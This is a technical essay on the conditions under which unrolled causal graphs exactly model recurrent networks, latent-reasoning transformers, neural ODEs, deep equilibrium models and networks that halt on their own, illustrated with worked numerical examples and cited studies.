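| Thought positions' cache only | 27 |
| Both | 47 |
| Prompt's cache only | 0 |

These results come from small models and artificial problems, and the location of the information varied. In three newly trained networks of the same kind, it was not in the same place as in the main model. In models with 8 billion parameters, copying the prompt's cache almost always changed the answer, while copying the thoughts' cache never did. There is therefore no general rule for which part of the cache one can leave out, and the safe choice is to include all of it.

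An incomplete state also makes it hard to correct a network's errors. Kavuncu and Hafez tested CoTFormer, a looped transformer that caches the keys and values of every earlier pass. When the model had gone wrong, they could correct it more reliably by replacing its current state and clearing the cache than by replacing the state alone. If the graph were only a chain of current states, replacing one would cut off the influence of everything earlier, so clearing the cache would make no difference.

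### A coarser graph can still be correct

Leaving the cell state out of the drawing is harmless if one adds the arrows that this requires. Substituting the equation for c_t into itself again and again gives, for a cell that starts at 0,

c_t = i_t c̃_t + f_t i_{t-1} c̃_{t-1} + f_t f_{t-1} i_{t-2} c̃_{t-2} + …

The sum goes back to step 1. The gates and the new content at each step s depend on h_{s-1} and x_s, so h_t depends on every earlier hidden vector and every input so far. If the graph has arrows into h_t from all of them, it can omit the cell and still be exact for every intervention on the hidden vectors. It distinguishes runs A and B above by their histories. It can't represent an intervention on the cell itself, because it has no node for the cell.

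For this kind of LSTM, computing the old cell state as h_{t-1}/o_{t-1} would remove most of the long arrows, but the resulting graph would be wrong under some interventions. Since h_t = o_t c_t, the formula is correct in every undisturbed run with an open output gate. But if someone sets h_5 to 0, it gives a cell state of 0, while the real cell keeps its value. This is the same error as using b to work out a in the previous section's example.

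The thoughts of a model like Coconut allow the same choice. One can draw a chain whose state includes the cache, or leave out the cache and draw arrows from the prompt and all earlier thoughts. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, use the second kind of graph, in which

H_t = f_t(H_1, …, H_{t-1}, x, ε_t)

where H_t is the thought at step t, x is the problem and ε_t is noise. This suits their experiments, which replace whole thoughts. Ding and colleagues replace cached values while leaving the thoughts alone, so they need a graph with the cache in it.

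Li and colleagues also measured how strongly changing one thought affects the answer the model would give at each later step. They found many strong effects that skip over steps. These effects fit a graph with long arrows but don't prove that the arrows are needed, because each change passed through all the later thoughts. An effect of step 1 on step 6 may have traveled through steps 2 to 5 in a form that the measurements at those steps missed. The better reason for including long arrows is that the program reads the cache.

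Enlarging the state can also remove long arrows. If an update depends on a value from k steps ago, the current value alone isn't a complete state. *DSSMs* (2026), which concerns networks with built-in delays, restores the usual one-step form by adding the past k values to the state. The graph is then a chain again, but the size of the state and the amount of computation grow with the delay.

A graph is missing a cause, and is therefore wrong rather than coarse, if a variable differs between two runs in which all its drawn causes have the same values. These can include runs with interventions. Runs A and B are such a pair for the chain of hidden vectors, but not for the graph with long arrows.

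### The order of computation

The induction needs a first variable in every step. If two units read each other's current values, there is none. Suppose that

a_t = x_t + 0.5b_t

b_t = 0.5a_t

When x_t is 3, these equations have exactly one solution, a_t = 4 and b_t = 2. An ordinary program can't evaluate them in one pass because it needs each value to compute the other. It might start with b_t = 0 and alternately update a_t and b_t. After one round, it has a_t = 3 and b_t = 1.5, and after two rounds, 3.75 and 1.875. If it stops there, the graph with the loop gives the wrong values for the program, even though the equations have a unique solution. Giving each round its own copies of a and b fixes this. If the program instead uses b from the previous step, the arrow from b to a should start at b_{t-1}, which removes the loop.

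Transformers that feed back their thoughts don't have this problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a thought cannot depend on itself or on later thoughts.

A graph without loops can still have the wrong update order. In Rule 30, the automaton Kavuncu and Hafez use, every cell is 0 or 1, and all cells update at once. A cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbor is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is 1. On a ring of four cells, the row 0100 becomes 1110. If a program instead updates the cells in place from left to right, later cells read some new values, and the row becomes 1001. A graph that takes all its arrows from the previous row is exact when the cells update at once, but wrong when they update from left to right in place.

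A graph can be exact even when units update one at a time. If the order is always the same, one can draw the arrows to match it. If the order varies, each update can be its own step, with an extra variable u_t that specifies which unit to update. That unit follows its rule, and the others keep their old values. If the order depends on the state, u_t needs arrows from the state. If the order depends on which processor finishes first, the graph is exact only if someone records the order.

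### Inputs and starting states

An exact graph must also show where the inputs come from. In the previous section's example, b supplied the later inputs, so reusing recorded inputs after an intervention gave a wrong result. Whether a graph needs arrows into the inputs can depend on how the network is used. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) describes two ways to run a network that predicts a series of measurements. In teacher forcing, a training method, the network receives the true measurement at every step, whatever it predicted. When it runs freely, it receives its own last prediction. A graph without arrows from predictions to inputs is exact under teacher forcing but wrong when the network runs freely, even though the weights are the same.

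Some training runs mix the two. In scheduled sampling, the program randomly uses either the true measurement or the prediction as the input at each step. An exact graph then needs a node for this random choice. The input at each step has arrows from the choice, the measurement and the prediction, and its equation sets it equal to the measurement or the prediction, depending on the choice.

A wrong starting state can cause an error that never goes away. In the a, b network of the previous section, suppose that a starts at 1 but the graph starts it at 0. The error in a halves at each step and soon becomes tiny. Unit b adds up these errors, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so it ends up almost 2 too low in the graph and stays there. The graph's starting state can be wrong if a program doesn't reset the hidden state between sequences, so that each run begins where the last one ended.

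### Noise, and what would have happened otherwise

Many networks use random draws, at least during training. In *Zoneout* (2016), each unit of an LSTM's state randomly either keeps its old value or updates as usual. The proof treats random draws as inputs, so the graph is exact for each set of draws. For the probabilities to be right as well, the graph must show which steps share a draw.

Suppose two programs each have a counter that starts at 0 and, at each step, either goes up by 1 or stays the same, with equal probability. The first program makes a new random draw at every step, so after two steps its counter is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The second makes one draw at the start and uses it throughout, so its counter is 0 or 2, with probability 1/2 each. Any single step has the same probabilities in both programs, but a graph with independent noise at each step is wrong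 for the second. The second program needs a graph with one noise variable that has an arrow to every step.

To work out what would have happened in a particular run if something had been different (a counterfactual), we also need to reuse the noise from that run. Suppose h_t = h_{t-1} + e_t, where h_0 = 0 and each e_t is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the draws are 1, −1 and 1, then h_1, h_2 and h_3 are 1, 0 and 1. If we set h_1 to 0 and keep the other draws, h_2 is −1 and h_3 is 0, so the intervention lowers h_3 by 1. With new draws at steps 2 and 3, h_3 could be −2, 0 or 2, a change of −3, −1 or 1. The average change over many reruns is still −1, but a single rerun mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of the new draws.

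Averaging doesn't help with some measures. Li and colleagues set one thought to zero and count how often the final answer changes. If a model ignored its thoughts and answered yes or no by tossing a fair coin, half of its answers would change when the coin was tossed again after the intervention, even though the intervention had no effect. Reusing the original tosses would leave every answer unchanged. Li and colleagues avoid random choices where they can and otherwise reuse the randomness of the original run.

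Starting both runs from the same random seed is a common way to do this, but it can fail. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but doesn't fix which variable gets each number. If the intervention makes the program skip one draw, every later variable gets a different number. Storing a separate draw for each variable at each step is safer.

The graph must also use the noise in the same way as the program. Suppose h is 0 or 1, and e is a fair coin flip that is also 0 or 1. One program outputs e, and another outputs 1 if e and h differ and 0 otherwise. Both programs output 1 half of the time whatever value we give h, so we can't tell them apart by measuring only output probabilities. But if we change h in a particular run and keep e the same, only the second program's output changes. A graph with the right probabilities can therefore still give wrong answers to counterfactual questions.

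### When equal inputs give different results

The last condition requires that equal arguments give equal results. Computers do not always meet it, because they store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add. Graphics processors (GPUs) split large sums into parts, and how they do this can depend on the hardware and on how many requests they are processing together.

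Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models under 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of problems processed together). The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling played no part. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics competition across configurations was about 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and 0 with a 32-bit format.

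Tiny differences between runs can change the rest of the text because the model feeds each chosen word back in. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run with the same text so far gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two runs chose different words and were continuing different texts from then on.

Treating the configuration as part of the network and never changing it restores exactness. Keeping the same hardware is not enough, because a server's workload changes all the time. Qin and colleagues ran the model Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a widely used server program, and compared its next-word scores bit by bit. With default settings, only 177 of 296 comparisons matched when they changed which requests ran together. A special mode of vLLM made all of them match for this model, but not for a second model, Gemma 3 4B. On the server that Qin and colleagues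 built, all 5,488 comparisons across seven models matched.

Qin and colleagues point out that a server could meet their definition of reproducibility while consistently giving scores that differ from those the model should produce. A graph built from the model's intended equations would then be wrong in the same way every time.

Reusing stored results can also mislead experimenters. A server that runs short of memory may delete part of the cache and later recompute it from the text. If an experimenter had changed a value in that part, recomputing it would undo the intervention without warning. The graph would still show the effects of the changed value even though the network no longer did.

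When exact agreement isn't possible, one can measure how close the graph comes. Geiger and colleagues define an approximate version of their test, which requires a measure of distance between two sets of values, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarize the distances, such as their average. But if rounding changes a word in only a few runs, the average distance can be small even though the graph is completely wrong about those runs, whereas the largest distance would reveal the errors.

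## What if the network runs in continuous time, or is observed only at some steps?

The proof of exactness in the previous section applies to networks that run in discrete steps. A network defined by a differential equation has no such steps. Other networks have steps, but the experimenter records only some of them, or the network's output is the state the steps converge to. An unrolled graph can still be useful in these cases, as long as it is clear which system the graph describes.

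### A differential equation has no next step

An ordinary recurrent network computes its next state, whereas the network in a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) computes the rate at which the hidden state changes, dh/dt = f(h; W). The hidden state therefore moves continuously. Because there is always another moment between any two, no state comes directly before the state at time 1, so there is no previous state from which to draw an arrow.

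Computers handle such equations by taking small steps. Euler's method, the simplest, treats the rate as constant during a step of length Δ:

h(t + Δ) = h(t) + Δ f(h(t); W)

The equation dh/dt = −h, starting from h = 1 at time 0, has the exact solution e^(−t), which is 0.368 at time 1. Euler's method with step size Δ multiplies h by 1 − Δ at every step.

| Step size | Steps | h at time 1 | h at time 1, with h set to 2 at time 0.5 |
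|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.349 | 1.181 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.366 | 1.210 |
| True solution | none | 0.368 | 1.213 |

Each of the first three rows describes a recurrent network with an ordinary unrolled graph. The graph with steps of 0.5 is exact for the program that takes those steps, with or without the intervention. It only approximates the differential equation, and it has no node for some interventions, such as setting h at time 0.25.

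One variable can also affect another in the equation even when the program's unrolled graph has no path between them. Suppose that db/dt = a and dc/dt = b, that b and c start at 0, and that a is always 1. The true value of c is t²/2, or 0.125 at time 0.5. In Euler's method, an effect crosses only one arrow per step. With steps of 0.5, a has no path to c by time 0.5, so c is still 0. With steps of 0.1, c is 0.1 at that time. In the equation, a starts to affect c immediately, though only slightly at first.

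### What training produces

A neural ODE is trained using a solver that takes discrete steps, and the learned equation may depend on those steps. Suppose the data come from dh/dt = −h, and we fit dh/dt = −kh to values recorded every 0.5 time units, using Euler steps of the same length. The recorded values shrink by a factor of 0.6065 per step, so the best fit has 1 − 0.5k = 0.6065, which gives k = 0.787. Starting from h = 1, the trained program gives the correct value at time 1, 0.368. A near-perfect solver applied to the learned equation gives 0.455, because it removes the Euler error that the error in k had compensated for.

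*On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) proves a general version of this. Training approximates a modified equation, which for Euler's method differs from the true equation by an amount proportional to the step size, so the trained model can be interpreted as the true equation only if the steps used in training were sufficiently fine.

The same thing happens in trained classifiers. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs with various step sizes on two artificial tasks and two standard image datasets, then tested them with other solvers. Models trained with large steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a more precise solver. On one artificial task, steps of 1/8 made the paths of different inputs cross. Exact solutions of such an equation cannot cross, because the current state alone determines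 where the path goes next. Below a critical step size, which differed between datasets, switching to an equally or more accurate solver made no clear difference.

Ott and colleagues conclude that a network trained with coarse steps forms a discrete system together with its solver. The unrolled graph describes such a model correctly, while the differential equation is misleading. By contrast, *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) finds that the choice of solver hardly affected training, but attributes this to the system's simplicity and warns that it may not hold for more complex systems.

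The graph has to match the solver the program uses. The midpoint method first computes a trial value halfway through each step, then uses the rate there for the whole step. For dh/dt = −h with h = 1 at time 0 and steps of 0.5, it gives 0.391 at time 1. An experimenter who wants to change the trial value needs a node for it. An adaptive solver chooses the length of each step from the state, so the step length needs a node too, and an intervention may change the times at which the program computes values.

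### Is it legitimate to choose a step size?

Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, accept that dividing time into finite steps is reasonable but prefer causal models that can represent continuous time directly. They object that, for each system, the modeler must design new approximate equations and argue that these equations are good enough. The modeler must also choose a step size, which depends on the system and the question, and check that the results don't depend on this choice. Peters and Halpern would rather keep such numerical problems separate from causal ones.

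This objection is weak when the system is a program, because its author has already chosen the equations and the step size. It matters for conclusions about the differential equation, or about something in the world that the equation describes.

There is a good theoretical argument for using steps even when the network runs in continuous time. In *Causal interpretation of stochastic differential equations*, Sokol and Hansen (2013) study differential equations with continuous random noise. They unroll the Euler steps into a graph in which each variable has an arrow to its own next value and to the next value of every variable whose rate depends on it. They show that intervening on this graph and then letting the step size shrink to zero gives the same result as intervening on the differential equation directly. The intervention may hold a variable constant or make it a function of the other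 variables.

The proof requires the functions to be Lipschitz, which means that changing the state by some amount changes the rate by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. Without this condition, a step size that works on undisturbed runs can fail under intervention. For example, with dh/dt = −h³, Euler steps of 0.1 work well from h = 1, and h declines smoothly. If an experimenter sets h to 5, the next values are −7.5 and 34.7, and they keep growing in magnitude, while the true solution falls toward 0. The step size should therefore also be checked under the interventions of interest, by halving it and seeing whether the answers change.

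Smaller steps don't help if the differential equation itself is the wrong causal model. Suppose X is a continuous random walk W that starts at 0, and X determines Y through Y = X². Setting X to 1 should then make Y equal to 1. A differential equation for Y that contains both X and the noise W can describe the same undisturbed paths, but setting X to 1 in that equation gives Y = t + 2W. This is a special case of an example by Sokol and Hansen, who trace the error to replacing X by W in one place. They also stress that setting a variable in such an equation makes sense only if the variables do not affect the noise, and that data usually cannot show whether this is true.

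### Recording only some of the steps

Consider a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, each one step later:

X_t = 0.5X_{t-1}, Y_t = X_{t-1}, Z_t = Y_{t-1}

| Step | X | Y | Z | Z, with Y_3 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If we record only the even steps, substitution gives

X_t = 0.25X_{t-2}, Y_t = 0.5X_{t-2}, Z_t = X_{t-2}

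X now has a direct arrow to Z, although in the network it affects Z only through Y. The arrow from Y to Z has disappeared. Setting Y_2 to 100 changes Z_3, which nobody records, but leaves Z_4 at 2, so an experimenter who works only at even steps would conclude that Y has no effect on Z.

In the full network, setting Y_3 to 0 makes Z_4 equal to 0. The two-step graph has no node for Y_3, so it cannot represent this intervention. Setting Z_4 to 0 directly would give the right values at step 4, but this requires already knowing the result, and the graph would not show that the experimenter changed Y_3.

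The two-step graph is still exact for every intervention at an even step, because it includes the whole hidden state and its equations come from correctly substituting out the skipped steps. If the network had inputs, the graph would also need the inputs from those steps. It would be a mistake to read the graph's arrows as the network's connections.

An effect can also vanish between two recorded steps because the network compensates for it, a pattern called perfect adaptation. Suppose that a keeps its value, m copies a one step late, and b_t = a_{t-1} − m_{t-1}. If all three are 0 and someone sets a to 1 at step 0, b is 1 at step 1 and 0 again at step 2. Since a_1 and m_1 both equal a_0, b_2 = a_1 − m_1 is 0 whatever a_0 is. The graph of even steps therefore has no arrow from a to b.

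Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, treat discrete-time causal models in general as projections of continuous systems. They construct a projection in two stages. The first, time-splitting, cuts a run into intervals and single moments, and gives each variable a separate node and equation for each piece. Joining the pieces gives the original solution, so nothing is lost. Time-splitting also allows interventions that last for a limited time. Their running example is the repressilator, a loop of three genes in bacteria (lacI, tetR and cI) in which each gene's protein suppresses the next gene. They simulate switching off lacI for the first half of a run, after which the circuit returns to its usual behavior.

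Subsampling then keeps the chosen moments and removes the intervals between them. Boeken and Mooij prove that removing variables by proper substitution preserves the results of interventions on the remaining variables, if the equations have suitable solutions. The two-step graph above is a simple discrete case of this.

Statistical independence is more easily lost when the network is observed only at some steps. In the repressilator, the tetR protein also suppresses a fourth gene, GFP. If you know the tetR protein's level at every moment, the lacI protein's levels give no further information about GFP. But they may give some if you know the tetR protein's level at only three moments, because they carry information about its level between those moments.

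Boeken and Mooij warn that data recorded only at discrete times can distort both the inferred causal graph and the estimated effects. Researchers working from such data may draw a direct arrow from lacI to GFP that the real circuit doesn't have, or misjudge the size of an effect when they correct for a common cause they measured only occasionally.

### How long is one step?

Even if no steps are skipped, a modeler has to decide how much time a step represents. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) attaches a time step to every intervention and argues that each step of a model needs a clear meaning. In one of its examples, a person passes if they finish an eight-hour task by Friday. One model advances by a minute per step, so the task takes 480 steps, while another advances by a second per step.

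The two models disagree if we compare them step by step, because step 480 comes after eight hours in the one-minute model and after eight minutes in the one-second model. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore define a weaker kind of equivalence with a scale factor, here 60. The values at step i of the one-minute model must match those at step 60i of the one-second model, and the step number of every intervention is also multiplied by 60. This works in only one direction, because an intervention 90 seconds into the run has no counterpart in the one-minute model.

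Changing the scale can also change how long an intervention lasts. Suppose h grows by x per minute. Setting x to 1 for a single step adds 1 to h in a model with steps of one minute, but only 1/60 in a model with steps of one second. To make the same intervention in the finer model, the experimenter has to hold x at 1 for 60 steps.

The length of a time step also affects the number of variables. In the models of Gladyshev and colleagues, every arrow takes one step. If a thrown rock takes n steps to reach a bottle, the graph needs a chain of n − 1 hidden variables between the throw and the impact. One can merge the chain into a single variable, but several rocks may be in the air at once, so this variable needs a value for every combination of positions. With one-second steps, a two-second flight requires one hidden variable with two values. With steps of a tenth of a second, it requires 19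 such variables, or one merged variable with 2^19 = 524,288 values.

### When the output is an equilibrium

In a deep equilibrium model, the output is a state that the transition function leaves unchanged:

h* = f(h*, x; W)

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) introduced this design, which can use any numerical method that finds such a state. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes the simplest method, which starts from zero and applies f repeatedly until the state almost stops changing or the program reaches a maximum number of steps.

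The equation h = 0.5h + x has only one solution, h = 2x. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from h = 0, gives x, 1.5x, 1.75x and so on. After ten iterations, h is within 0.002x of the solution. These ten iterations have an ordinary unrolled graph, in which x has an arrow to every step.

This rule is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor, here one half. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that repeatedly applying a contraction converges from any starting state. So h always approaches 2x, and the effects of brief interventions fade. Adding 1 to h at iteration 3 raises h by only 0.008 at iteration 10, while raising x by 1 at every iteration raises it by almost 2. The equilibrium equation gives the effect of the lasting change in x but doesn't include the brief change in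 h.

Many update rules have the same equilibrium. With h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.2x, the equilibrium is again 2x, but ten iterations from zero reach only 1.303x. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014) points out more generally that different dynamics can yield the same structural causal model. It derives such models from how interventions change the equilibrium of differential equations. Such a model is enough for a researcher who only wants to know where the system ends up after a lasting intervention, provided that the endpoint doesn't depend on the starting state.

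### Several possible equilibria

The solutions of h = tanh(2h) are 0 and about ±0.957. If we start at h_0 = 0.1 and repeatedly replace h with tanh(2h), the state goes to 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and eventually 0.957. If we instead set h_2 to −0.1, the network ends at −0.957, while setting h_2 to 0.05 only delays its arrival at 0.957. An intervention at one step can therefore change the final state. To predict which solution the network will reach, we need the starting state and any intervention, which are in the unrolled graph but not in the equation.

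The solver also matters. The state 0 is unstable because repeatedly applying the rule carries any nearby state away from it. But Newton's method, which uses the slope of the equation to estimate where the solution lies, solves the same equation from the same starting state by jumping from 0.1 to −0.006 and then settling at 0. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) points out that defining a network by its equilibrium allows unstable solutions, which are left out when the network is viewed as infinitely deep with the same weights in every layer. It also distinguishes networks whose result depends on the path to the equilibrium from those whose result doesn't, and observes that networks often learn to be independent of the path even though nothing in their design guarantees it. Some designs do guarantee it. For example, *Positive concave deep equilibrium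 models* (2024) proves that its networks have exactly one equilibrium and that repeated application reaches it from any non-negative starting state.

Newer language models combine these features. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) describes Attractor Models, in which a transformer proposes an output and a second network refines it toward an equilibrium. The solver, Anderson acceleration, computes each new state from several earlier ones, so an exact graph needs arrows from all of them. A graph that shows only repeated applications of the refinement network would get the intermediate steps wrong.

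In an Attractor Model, the proposal is both the starting state and an input to every refinement step, so changing only the starting state is a different intervention from changing the proposal everywhere. If each proposal has a single stable equilibrium, the effect of changing only the starting state fades, but changing the proposal everywhere can move the equilibrium. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that training moves the proposal close to the equilibrium, so the solver can be removed afterwards with little loss. In normal use, the output then barely depends on the refinement steps, although changing the proposal still changes the output.

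Some equilibrium equations have infinitely many solutions, and the starting state determines which one the network reaches. If units a and b both replace their values with the average of the two, the equilibrium condition is a = b. Units that start at 1 and 3 both end at 2, while units that start at 4 and 6 both end at 5. But if an experimenter holds a at 7, b approaches 7 whatever its starting value.

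Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, found similar behavior in a basic chemical reaction, in which an enzyme binds another molecule, converts it and is released again. The equilibrium normally depends on the initial total of free and bound enzyme, but if an experimenter holds the amount of free enzyme fixed, it no longer depends on the starting amounts. Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model containing only the four equilibrium concentrations can represent all of this behavior. They instead propose a list of constraints, each with the interventions under which it still holds. For example, the total amount of enzyme stays constant unless someone intervenes on its free or bound form.

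Their constraints cover interventions that hold a variable fixed for all time. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes equilibrium causal models, which also emphasize the long-term effects of interventions. Neither approach is designed for a push at a single step, like the one that sent h = tanh(2h) to its negative solution. Predicting the result of such a push requires the state at that step and the rule the program applies afterwards.

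## What if the number of steps has no fixed limit?

An unrolled graph covers a fixed number of steps, but a network can run for longer. Some networks compute when to stop, so nobody knows the length of a run in advance. And some questions, such as whether a unit's value will ever exceed 10, concern every future step.

A run merely longer than the horizon causes little trouble. To extend a graph from step 100 to step 500, we add 400 more copies of each variable. No arrow points backward in time, so the new copies don't change any earlier values. We can also start a second graph from the hidden state at step 100. If we intervene at step 50, the second graph has to start from the altered state at step 100, not the one recorded without the intervention.

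### When the network decides when to stop

Language models usually stop when they produce a special end marker, and the counting networks of Grant and colleagues stop after writing as many symbols as they have read. A graph can represent such runs if we choose a maximum length and add a variable s, which is 0 while the network is running and 1 once it has halted. Once s is 1, every other variable keeps its value.

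Take a network that writes one symbol per step and stops when a counter c reaches 0. Its equations are

c_t = c_{t-1} − 1 if s_{t-1} = 0, and c_{t-1} otherwise

s_t = 1 if s_{t-1} = 1 or c_t = 0, and 0 otherwise

If the counter never starts above 5, every undisturbed run ends by step 5, so a graph with a horizon of 5 contains the whole run. Shorter runs fit in the same graph because their final state is copied forward to step 5. The table shows a run that starts at 3.

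| Step | c | s | c, with c_2 set to 4 | s, with c_2 set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting c_2 to 4 delays the halt until step 6, which is outside the graph. The values up to step 5 are still correct, but the graph no longer contains the network's final state. The value s_5 = 0 shows this. Without s, someone might mistake c_5 = 1 for the final value.

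The horizon therefore has to be long enough for the interventions as well as the inputs. If an experimenter's only change is to set c to a whole number from 0 to 10, no later than step 5, the run ends by step 15. For other interventions, no horizon is long enough. Setting c_2 to 0.5 makes the counter go from 0.5 to −0.5, so it never equals 0 and the network never halts. Setting s_3 to 0 in the undisturbed run also prevents halting, because c_4 is then −1.

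Many programs also stop after a maximum number of steps, even if the network hasn't halted. That limit is part of the system, so a graph with the same horizon is exact even for interventions that delay halting. If the network reaches the limit, the output is whatever it has produced by then.

The extra variable also allows some interventions in the graph that are impossible in the program. If the network halts at step 3, we can still set c_4 to 2 in the graph, even though the program has ended by then. We should exclude these interventions from the class for which we call the graph exact.

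In principle, a network with a hidden state of fixed size and no changing inputs always has a horizon, because its precision is limited. If the state can take N different values and the network hasn't halted after N steps, it must have repeated a state and will cycle forever. But a state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible values, a number with more than 4,800 digits, so this bound is useless in practice. The bound doesn't apply to a transformer whose cache grows at every step.

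### A graph that never ends

To cover all future steps at once, we can let the unrolled graph continue forever. Structural causal models usually have finitely many variables, and Peters and Halpern show what can go wrong without that limit. They consider an endless list of binary variables with the equations

X_1 = X_2, X_2 = X_3, X_3 = X_4, …

Suppose an infinite chain of variables X_1, X_2, X_3, ... can each be 0 or 1, and each X_n is caused by X_{n+1} and copies its value. The graph has no loops, but the equations have two solutions, all 0 and all 1. Setting X_5 to 1 makes X_1 to X_4 equal 1, but the variables from X_6 onward can still be all 0 or all 1.

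The problem is an endless chain of causes, in which each variable gets its value from the next. Peters and Halpern call dependence well-founded if there is no such chain. A model with well-founded dependence has exactly one solution. To see why it can't have two, suppose that two solutions differ at some variable. Both satisfy the same equation for it, so they must also differ at one of its causes, then at one of that cause's causes, and so on forever. This requires an infinite chain, which a well-founded model doesn't have.

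A recurrent network that starts at step 0 passes this test even if it runs forever. Going back from h_t through its causes, we reach the starting state after t steps, and each step has only finitely many units to pass through. The infinite unrolled graph therefore has exactly one solution for each starting state and input sequence. An intervention that sets variables to constants only removes arrows, so there is still exactly one solution, even if the intervention holds a unit at 1 forever. Geiger and colleagues wouldn't count that as an ordinary intervention, because they define ordinary interventions as changing only finitely many variables, but Peters and Halpern allow it.

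A network with no first step can fail the test. Suppose h_t = a·h_{t-1} for every whole number t, including negative ones. If a isn't 0, h_t = c·a^t is a solution for any constant c. With a = 0.5, the state could always be 0, or it could be 4 at step −2, 2 at step −1, 1 at step 0 and 0.5 at step 1. Setting h_0 to 1 determines every later value but not the earlier ones.

An infinite chain of causes can have several solutions, exactly one, or none. If h must stay between −1 and 1 and a is 0.5, the only solution is 0 at every step, because any other value doubles with each step into the past and eventually leaves the range. There is no solution for a counter that has always gone up by 1 per step and has never been negative, because a value of 3 now would have been −1 four steps ago.

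Every real program starts at some point, so these cases arise only when a modeler leaves out the starting state. Leaving it out can be reasonable when the starting state no longer matters, but the equations then need an extra condition, such as a limit on the size of h, to single out one solution.

### Causal models without equations

Peters and Halpern propose a more general model for systems with infinitely many variables, the generalized structural-equations model (GSEM). A GSEM lists the variables, their possible values and the allowed interventions. It also has a function that takes an allowed intervention and a context and returns a set of outcomes, each of which gives every variable a value. For a network, the context would be the starting state and inputs. The only requirement is that a variable set by the intervention has the chosen value in every outcome. The outcomes don't have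 to come from equations, and the set may contain no outcomes, one or infinitely many.

For a system of differential equations, the outcomes are the functions that follow the equations between interventions and take the chosen values where someone intervenes. Peters and Halpern apply this to an electrical circuit whose capacitor breaks if its charge ever exceeds 6. With their numbers, the charge at time t is 4 − 4cos(t/2), which passes 6 at about time 4.2. The operators can try three interventions:

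| Intervention | Highest charge from time 4 onwards |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Set the charge to 0 at time 4 | 9.4 |
| Hold the current at 0 from time 3 to time 4 | 4.3 |
| Set the current to 0 at time 4 | 5.7 |

Stopping the current works, but removing the charge makes things worse because the current keeps flowing and overshoots. Determining whether the charge ever exceeds 6 requires checking the entire future. We can do that here with a formula for the solution, but most trained networks have no such formula.

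A GSEM can represent some situations that a structural causal model with the same variables can't. In one of Peters and Halpern's examples, Suzy turns over one of two shells, and the house then turns over the other. She wins a dollar if she picked the right one. Both shells end up turned over whichever she picks, so no equation can compute her winnings from the state of the shells. Peters and Halpern acknowledge that adding a variable for her choice would solve this, but they consider it redundant because the intervention already describes the choice. In a network's graph, such a case would be a sign that a cause is missing.

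The drawback of this generality is that a GSEM has no graph, so methods that rely on arrows, such as the do-calculus (rules for working out the effects of interventions from a graph), don't apply. Even the idea that later events can't affect earlier ones needs a new definition. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) gives an example with three binary variables, A, B and C. Setting C to 0 makes A and B equal, and setting C to 1 makes them differ. In both cases A and B can each be 0 or 1, so C seems to affect neither until we look at them together. Halpern and Peters therefore require that an intervention not change which combinations of values all the earlier variables can take.

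If a recurrent network starts at step 0, its infinite graph already gives one outcome for every intervention and keeps the arrows, so a GSEM is unnecessary.

### Folding an infinite graph into a loop

Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort to show how an infinite graph without loops can turn into a finite one with loops. Bubble sort orders a list by going through it from left to right, comparing each pair of neighbors and swapping them if the left one is larger. It repeats these passes until one changes nothing. Like a recurrent network, it applies one rule repeatedly to a state, which here is the current list.

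Their causal model has a row of variables for each pass. In each row, some variables hold the list, some hold the larger value being carried to the right, and some record the result of each comparison. The rows are infinite in number and length, with a blank value for unused places, so one model covers lists of any length and any number of passes.

Geiger and colleagues then simplify the model in three stages. First, they remove the comparisons and carried values by substitution, which leaves only the lists. After a pass, each place except the last holds the smaller of two numbers: the next element of the old list, and the largest element up to this place. The last place holds the largest element of all. (The recursive formula printed in the paper contains a slip. It turns 3, 1, 2 into a list with 1 in both of the first two places.)

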